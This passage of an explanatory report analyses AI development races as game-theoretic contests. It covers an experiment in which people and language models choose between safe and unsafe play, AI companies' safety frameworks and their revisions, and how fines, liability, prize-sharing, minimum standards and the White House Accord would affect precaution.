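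Unsafe play showed no sign of the predicted collapse between 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison, committing to it publicly before collecting the data, and found a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. People did choose Unsafe more often at 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation, but this result is less secure. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the remaining differences could easily have been due to chance.

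The simulations matched the human results only when copying was very noisy. In the best-fitting version, a simulated player who considers copying someone earning 50 points more does so only 62% of the time. With that much noise, even a game with a sharp threshold produces a gentle slope on average.

### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is mixed, although the paper's title emphasises it. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first choice of the race. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was instead estimated to raise those odds. In a simpler analysis that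 treated all rounds alike, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this could be due to chance. The effect of position is hard to separate from habit, because people who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead by doing so.

There is better evidence that people copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The figure was only 1.3 in the preregistered analysis, which allowed some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, and that could be chance (*p* = 0.057). All these findings about position and copying are exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they don't establish cause and effect. If people do copy, the linear example omits this effect, because a rival's conduct makes no difference in it.

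*Humans Are More Diverse* shows that individual rates of Unsafe play covered nearly the whole range at each risk level, so players weren't all either fully careful or fully reckless. But the game rewards mixtures that the linear example doesn't, as the single Unsafe round shows. Each person played only one race at one risk level, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have switched abruptly if the risk or the prize had changed.

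### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* also gave the game to seven language models. The researchers recorded 60 players per model, each racing a copy of the same model, and compared them with 340 people. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

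The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. Each figure for a model comes from 20 players.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

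At a maximum risk of 10%, all 20 players using Gemini 3 Flash and all 20 using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took no precaution, choosing Unsafe every time. Their precaution increased gradually as the maximum risk rose.

Claude Opus 5 came closest to all-or-nothing behaviour. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which the paper calls a step function. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which is what we would expect if it always did so at 10% risk and never at 60% or 90%.

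This differs from the jump in the linear example, where each contestant does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Two players who always choose Unsafe earn more than two who always choose Safe only if the maximum risk is below about 13%. Claude Opus 5 therefore did roughly what was best for both players together. At a maximum risk of 60%, a selfish player facing a careful copy would have chosen Unsafe once and taken the prize.

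People were much more varied than most of the models. A computer program sorted the 760 human and AI players by their choices and positions in the first five rounds, and found eleven common patterns. Human players fell into all eleven. The Claude Opus 5 players all fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano players fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its players fitted no common pattern.

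The models' choices may reflect the wording of the task more than how the models weigh risks. When the researchers changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test of how well it understood the game, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may be better at this, but a model could always choose Safe without calculating anything.

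### An experiment with a shared loss

Neither study tests how contestants respond to a shared catastrophe. A setback takes away the winner's earnings but not the loser's, so contestants don't endanger each other and there is no hazard externality. Losing on purpose can be profitable because the loser is completely safe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their design leaves out collective risk.

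Players in a public goods game share the benefits of contributing, but they don't race. An experimenter could combine a race with a shared loss by using the linear example directly. Each participant would start with enough money to cover the loss and choose any level of precaution from 0 to 100% at each of several prizes. The winner would keep the prize after a catastrophe in one version of the experiment, while in the other the catastrophe would destroy the prize too.

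The numbers used so far would make a poor test. When a catastrophe destroys a prize of 60, the best choice is one-third precaution, but dropping it all costs a participant only about 1.3% of its expected payoff. Hardly anyone would notice. A worst-case risk of 60% instead of 20% gives participants a stronger reason to choose carefully. If *a* is still 0.5 and *D* is still 100, the predicted levels of precaution are:

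| Prize | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize survives a catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe destroys the prize | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

In the second version, a participant who dropped all precaution at a prize of 1,200 would lose 22.5 of an expected 390, or about 6%. In both versions, a participant's best choice doesn't depend on what the rival does, so the experimenter wouldn't need to measure trust. Because each person would face every prize, the results would also show whether individuals switch abruptly or only the average changes smoothly.

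### What companies promise to do about careless rivals

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they expect to need as their models become more capable. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all take account of what other developers do, but in different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on legal compliance, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

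OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

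Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate clause of this kind for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Rivals' models are one of several factors the company considers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. The list of deployment considerations for models that could speed up AI research doesn't mention rivals' models, though the company may still compare its security with theirs.

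Anthropic has gone furthest in making delay depend on what its rivals do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

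Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. It says it would still strongly consider a pause, and it lists safeguards it plans to maintain whatever others do.

### How the rules changed

Anthropic's written safety policy was stricter before the company rewrote it in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy linked each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, and reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

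Anthropic could drop its whole promise to pause in a single rewrite, which looks like a jump, while reducing its actual precaution only slightly or not at all. The promise concerned future models, and removing it didn't switch off the safeguards on existing ones.

Anthropic has made many other changes in small steps. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between comprehensive risk assessments from three months to as much as six, arguing that the faster schedule left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, it narrowed the list of insiders that one of its security standards had to guard against. In July 2026, it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the complete risk reports, and required instead that at least 200 employees see them. Other steps tightened the rules. In April 2026, for instance, it gave the Long Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee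 the company, the power to request outside reviews. These changes show that a company's safety rules can move by small amounts, but they aren't evidence that a larger prize gradually reduced Anthropic's precaution, because the company gave reasons other than competition for the steps that loosened its rules.

Google DeepMind's reasoning about rivals has been more stable. Its 2025 version called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's security does much less good if others don't match it (Google DeepMind, 2025). The 2026 version applies much the same argument to certain safeguards more generally. It also adds lower capability thresholds, with safeguards in proportion to the risk, so there are more steps between ordinary and maximum protection.

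### Has any company used these clauses?

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. The February rewrite was therefore a response to expected competition. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses its clause. Google DeepMind weighs rivals' models together with several other considerations, so it is much harder for outsiders to know whether a rival's carelessness changed a decision.

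The clauses fit some models of the race better than others. In the linear example, a contestant has no reason to change its own precaution when a rival is careless. Google DeepMind's argument about similar public models is closer to the RAND model, where a second accelerating country adds no danger. Suppose an AI model without safeguards gives attackers a 5% chance of success this year, and a second such model raises it to 5.5%. The first company to release adds five percentage points of risk and the second adds half a point, so the second has much less reason to hold back.

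Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads resembles the 2013 model with public capabilities. In that model, the leader takes steadily less precaution as its lead shrinks, whereas Anthropic's promise has a single cut-off, when the company no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic could still respond gradually by shortening a delay as a rival catches up.

OpenAI's clause also starts with a yes-or-no condition and leaves the size of the response open. OpenAI could shorten one test by a few days or reduce its safeguards almost to its rival's level. If two companies both followed such a rule, neither could start a downward spiral by undercutting the other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other when it relaxed its safeguards. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards.

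### What safety spending can show

All three companies employ people to work on safety, but their level of precaution could still be zero, because *s* includes only work that slows a company down.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 150 of whom work on safety. Sixty make its chatbot more reliable, which customers want. Fifty prepare documents that the law requires, and 30 protect the company's models from theft, which also stops rivals from copying them. The last 10 run tests that delay releases and bring no commercial benefit. The company could truthfully announce that 15% of its staff work on safety, but precaution is only 1% of its effort if we exclude work that the law requires or that benefits the business.

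AI developers' safety work serves purposes that are just as mixed. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic plans ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers, which would help prevent a catastrophe and protect valuable property. Measuring the share of staff or computing power devoted to safety would not separate these purposes.

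Almost any precaution might improve a company's reputation, so a defender of the zero corner could use this argument to explain away every example, and the theory would then predict nothing. A fair test needs a precaution that causes a loss the company can't plausibly recover. If a developer held back a finished model for months while a close rival released a similar one, and neither customers nor regulators had asked for the delay, that would be good evidence of positive precaution.

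### Leaders who want everyone to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

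These statements are compatible with zero precaution. In the linear example, two racing contestants would both support a general slowdown, but either would gain by racing while the other slowed. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in the year that no company could slow development alone without help from regulators.

Company leaders might also have commercial reasons to support a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already ahead.

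The statements could still change what companies do if each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves if each expects the other to, and race otherwise. Public support from several leaders might then help move an industry from racing to pacing, even if the prize and the danger stayed the same, but it would have no effect in the linear example.

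### How to tell a jump from a gradual cut

The most useful evidence would be how much costly precaution a company takes at several sizes of prize. If precaution stayed between the extremes while the prize grew substantially, the company would not be following the linear example. If precaution stayed high for years and then almost vanished after a small increase in the prize, a jump would be a more likely explanation.

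The table gives two invented histories of how many days a company delays each finished model for safety tests. In both, the prize doubles from one release to the next.

| Release | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual cut | 60 days | 45 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Jump | 60 days | 60 days | 2 days | 2 days |

Even these histories could mislead, because automated testing might cut the delay from 60 days to 20 without letting more faults through. An observer would also need to know how much risk the company was willing to accept. And if the prize doubles between releases, precaution could decline steeply but smoothly in between, so the company in the second row might have been following the slightly bent danger curve (*k* = 1.1) from the earlier example.

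Safety frameworks create another problem because they use thresholds. When a model crosses one, the company may add many safeguards at once, even if the best level of precaution rises smoothly with the danger. An observer should therefore compare models of similar capability that were released under similar laws but with a different prize or closeness of rivals.

Testing for all-or-nothing behaviour requires records of individual companies, because the industry's average level of precaution can fall smoothly even when every company cuts its own abruptly.

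Observing what happens when the prize shrinks would also help. A company in the linear example would restore full precaution as soon as the prize fell back below the threshold. If its choice also depended on its rivals, it might stay reckless for longer, as in the earlier example with two independent sources of danger.

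## What does a corner change for fines, prize-sharing and safety rules?

A government could discourage racing by fining careless companies, making the winner share its prize, or requiring a minimum level of precaution. If a company is at a corner, a weak fine may have no effect, while a slightly stronger one may change its behaviour completely. A company at an interior solution usually responds a little to a weak fine and a little more to a stronger one.

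With *a* kept at 0.5, *q* at 0.2 and *D* at 100, and a prize of 60, neither contestant in the linear example takes any precaution, the risk is 20%, and each expects a payoff of 10. If danger instead rises with the square of speed (*k* = 2), each takes a precaution of 0.25 and the risk is about 11%.

### Fines and rewards

Suppose a regulator fines each contestant in proportion to the precaution it omits, so that a fine of 6 costs 6 at zero precaution and 3 at half precaution. In the linear example, dropping all precaution brings a contestant 15 in expected prize money and 10 in expected damage. The net gain is 5, so only a fine above 5 changes its choice. When *k* is 2, its best speed is

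(15 − fine)/20.

| Fine | Precaution, linear | Risk, linear | Precaution, *k* = 2 | Risk, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.25 | 11% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 20% | 0.375 | 8% |
| 5 | any level | 0–20% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 6 | 1 | 0% | 0.55 | 4% |
| 15 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

In the linear example, a fine of 4 lowers each contestant's expected payoff from 10 to 6 without making anyone safer. At a fine of 6, both contestants take full precaution and pay no fine, and each has an expected payoff of 30. Companies at a corner would therefore have good reason to oppose a weak fine and support a strong one, as long as it applied to their rivals too.

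A reward for precaution has the same threshold of 5, but somebody has to fund it. Just above the threshold, the two contestants would collect about 10 in total.

Penalties must also exceed a threshold to work in the evolutionary race of Han and colleagues, where developers can only be safe or unsafe. Using the earlier numbers, with a prize worth 100 a round, we calculate that copying favours safe play if the penalty exceeds about 3 a round when unsafe play carries a 75% risk of disaster. At a 50% risk, the penalty must exceed 31. A reward of the same size for safe developers would work equally well.

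At a 20% risk, the penalty would have to exceed 65. It would leave the developers worse off, because they earn 60 a round if all are unsafe and 50 if all are safe. Such a penalty makes sense only if a disaster would also hurt other people.

### Liability for a catastrophe

A regulator has to measure precaution to set a fine. Liability requires only that a court can tell who caused the catastrophe and that the company can pay. In the linear example, a contestant at full speed has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it takes full precaution if it would owe more than 50. If its assets are worth only 40, liability cannot change its choice, however large the award. When *k* is 2, a liability of 40 still raises its precaution from 0.25 to 0.46.

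Nobody can collect anything after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so Tan proposes that a developer post capital before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. The developer would forfeit that capital if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

In Tan's deployment race, the shared loss cancels out, but a private liability falls only on the leader. In the earlier example, the prize is 20, deployment costs 8 and *D* is 100. If π is the chance that the system is safe and *L* is the liability for an unsafe one, the players deploy once

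20π = 8 + (1 − π)*L*.

| Liability, *L* | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety at deployment | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Tan's "double liability rule" sets *L* at 2*D*, the combined loss of the two players. The players then deploy only when their combined expected payoff is no longer negative. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a partial liability would still help. The table supports this, since the first 10 of liability adds 20 percentage points of safety and the last 100 adds less than 5. This depends on players responding gradually, as they do in Tan's model. In the linear example, a partial liability might have no effect.

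Under Tan's formula, a developer pays the liability only when the system is unsafe, but in the proposed scheme a developer without a certificate loses its capital even if nothing goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, the scheme requires much less capital. For a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe, a certain loss of 40 deters as much as a liability of 200. The drawback is that the scheme depends entirely on the certifier, who must judge how safe the system is before anyone has used it.

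Even the full liability doesn't remove the fear of coming second. If the prize is 60 and the system is 80% safe, a player facing a liability of 200 expects to lose 20 whether it deploys or lets its rival deploy. Liability delays deployment until the pair breaks even, but each player may still deploy at an expected loss to itself. Tan also warns that a leader might consider the forfeited capital a reasonable price for total dominance.

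### Sharing the prize

Prize-sharing reduces the reward for speed because every unit the winner gives the loser narrows the gap between their shares by two. In the linear example, with a prize of 60, contestants take no precaution until that gap falls below 40, so the loser must receive more than 10, or one sixth of the prize. When *k* is 2, smaller shares also reduce speed. Giving the loser one twelfth of the prize lowers speed from 0.75 to 0.625, and giving it one sixth lowers speed to 0.5.

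If the winner instead gives money to a cause that both contestants value equally, each unit given narrows the gap by only one unit. In the linear example, the winner would then have to give away more than a third of the prize.

In Tan's race with a prize of 20, the players deploy once the chance that the system is safe reaches 40% if the loser gets nothing, 50% if the loser gets a tenth of the prize, and 67% if the loser gets a fifth. With a share of 29%, they wait until the chance is about 95%, which is the joint optimum. At shares of 30% or more, each would rather leave the burden of deployment to the other, so both may wait even when the system is almost certainly safe. Tan regards sharing too much as a safer mistake than sharing too little, because people can recover from a delay but not from global ruin.

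A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the 2013 race of Armstrong and colleagues. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates and *d* the "donation enmity", which measures how much worse a donated prize is than winning, on a scale where 1 is as bad as disaster. The clause reduces the enmity between the firms from *e* to

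*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

When capabilities are public, the leader's precaution is its lead divided by this smaller number, capped at 1. The next table uses the same leader as before, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, and sets *d* at 0.4.

| Share of the prize pledged | 0% | 25% | 50% | 53% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's precaution | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
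| Laggard's expected payoff | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Small pledges help because precaution in this race responds gradually. The leader also benefits from pledging up to the point of full precaution, because it values a smaller prize that survives more than a larger one that a disaster might destroy. Firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

The model assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to make the sacrifice alone. It also assumes that the winner pays, but a company that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. If its rivals expect this, they will race as if the clause didn't exist.

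### A minimum standard

By contrast, even a weak minimum standard affects contestants at a corner, while those at an interior solution may already exceed it. If the regulator requires a precaution of at least 0.3, both contestants in the linear example take exactly 0.3, and the risk falls from 20% to 14%. Each contestant's expected payoff rises from 10 to 16, because neither falls behind the other. When *k* is 2, contestants already take 0.25, so the same standard lowers the risk only from 11% to 10%, and a standard of 0.2 would have no effect.

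With some danger curves, a standard leads contestants to take more precaution than it requires. Suppose the first shortcut adds most of the danger (*k* = 0.5) and the regulator requires a precaution of 0.6. A contestant at the highest speed still allowed would gain 6 in expected prize money but add 6.3 to its expected damage, so it does better to take full precaution.

Inspectors must be able to detect violations, and they need stronger penalties at a corner. In the linear example, a contestant that secretly ignores the 0.3 standard gains 1.5. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed 15. When *k* is 2, the contestant gains only 0.025 by returning to its preferred level, so a penalty of 0.25 is enough.

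Tan argues that verification can also increase risk late in a race, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

### The White House Accord

The main recent American agreement on AI safety contains neither fines nor a limit on speed. On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

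Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The text, as Gan quotes it, adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

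Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would gain as much from speed as before. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% of its computing power to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. If a common rule also governed research, the same safety share would lower it to 4.1%.

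Part of the difference arises because labs respond to the extra safety by racing harder. They raise the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. Gan's labs can do this at no cost because the model leaves out customer revenue. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. In the linear example, contestants divide their effort only between safety and speed, so a safety requirement automatically limits speed.

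Gan also considers audits that make safety research more productive. If safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But labs respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%.

In the model, a limit on research works much better if it binds every lab. The next table shows the probability of catastrophe when one lab or all three limit research to a given share of computing power.

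| Research share | One lab restrained | All labs restrained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

Even a moderate common limit helps. When one lab slows almost to a halt, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, but the industry gets only 27% of the benefit of a common rule. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. A binding agreement may raise antitrust questions, since competitors would be coordinating how fast they develop their products.

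Gan finds one alternative to a speed limit that would slow labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race for the prize. Delayed publication or secret research would restore some of the reason to race. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. It also leaves out the danger of criminals using those findings, because the only catastrophe it models is a loss of control.

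### Choosing a measure without knowing the danger curve

A regulator who doesn't know the danger curve could test a small fine. If precaution rises a little, contestants are probably at an interior solution. If nothing happens, a larger fine might still restore full precaution. In the linear example with a prize of 60, a fine of 2.5 has no effect because it is only half the threshold.

Small fines may work across a whole industry even if every contestant is at a corner. Suppose contestants' estimates of *q* are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, as in the earlier example of disagreement. At a prize of 60, a fine of 2.5 restores full precaution in a quarter of them, a fine of 5 in half, and a fine of 10 in all. The most optimistic contestants respond only to the largest fines, and they may be the ones a regulator most needs to reach.

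A temporary fine can have a lasting effect when contestants race only because they expect their rivals to. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, with the earlier numbers and a prize of 40, a penalty above 10 on acceleration makes both countries choose the baseline path whatever each expects the other to do. Once each trusts the other to stay on that path, the penalty can end. In the linear example, however, contestants would drop their precaution again as soon as the fine ended.

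Safety methods that don't slow development may lead contestants to take less precaution. Suppose such methods lower the worst-case risk from 20% to 15%. In the linear example with a prize of 60, contestants already take no precaution, so the risk falls to 15%. When *k* is 2, contestants drop the precaution they were taking, and the risk rises from 11% to 15%. Adding a minimum standard of 0.3 prevents this and lowers the risk to 10.5% in the linear example and about 7% when *k* is 2.

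A large enough fine can also work when the regulator doesn't know the danger curve. Full speed brings a contestant at most 15 in expected prize money, so a fine of 15 for taking no precaution removes its reason to race, whether danger rises in a straight line or a curve. Giving the loser half the prize has the same effect. To set the fine, the regulator must still estimate the prize and the speed advantage, and measure each contestant's precaution. Stopping all racing is too strict if delay does harm, for example because patients would die before a new treatment arrived. A lower fine would then be better, but the regulator would need to know the danger curve to set it.
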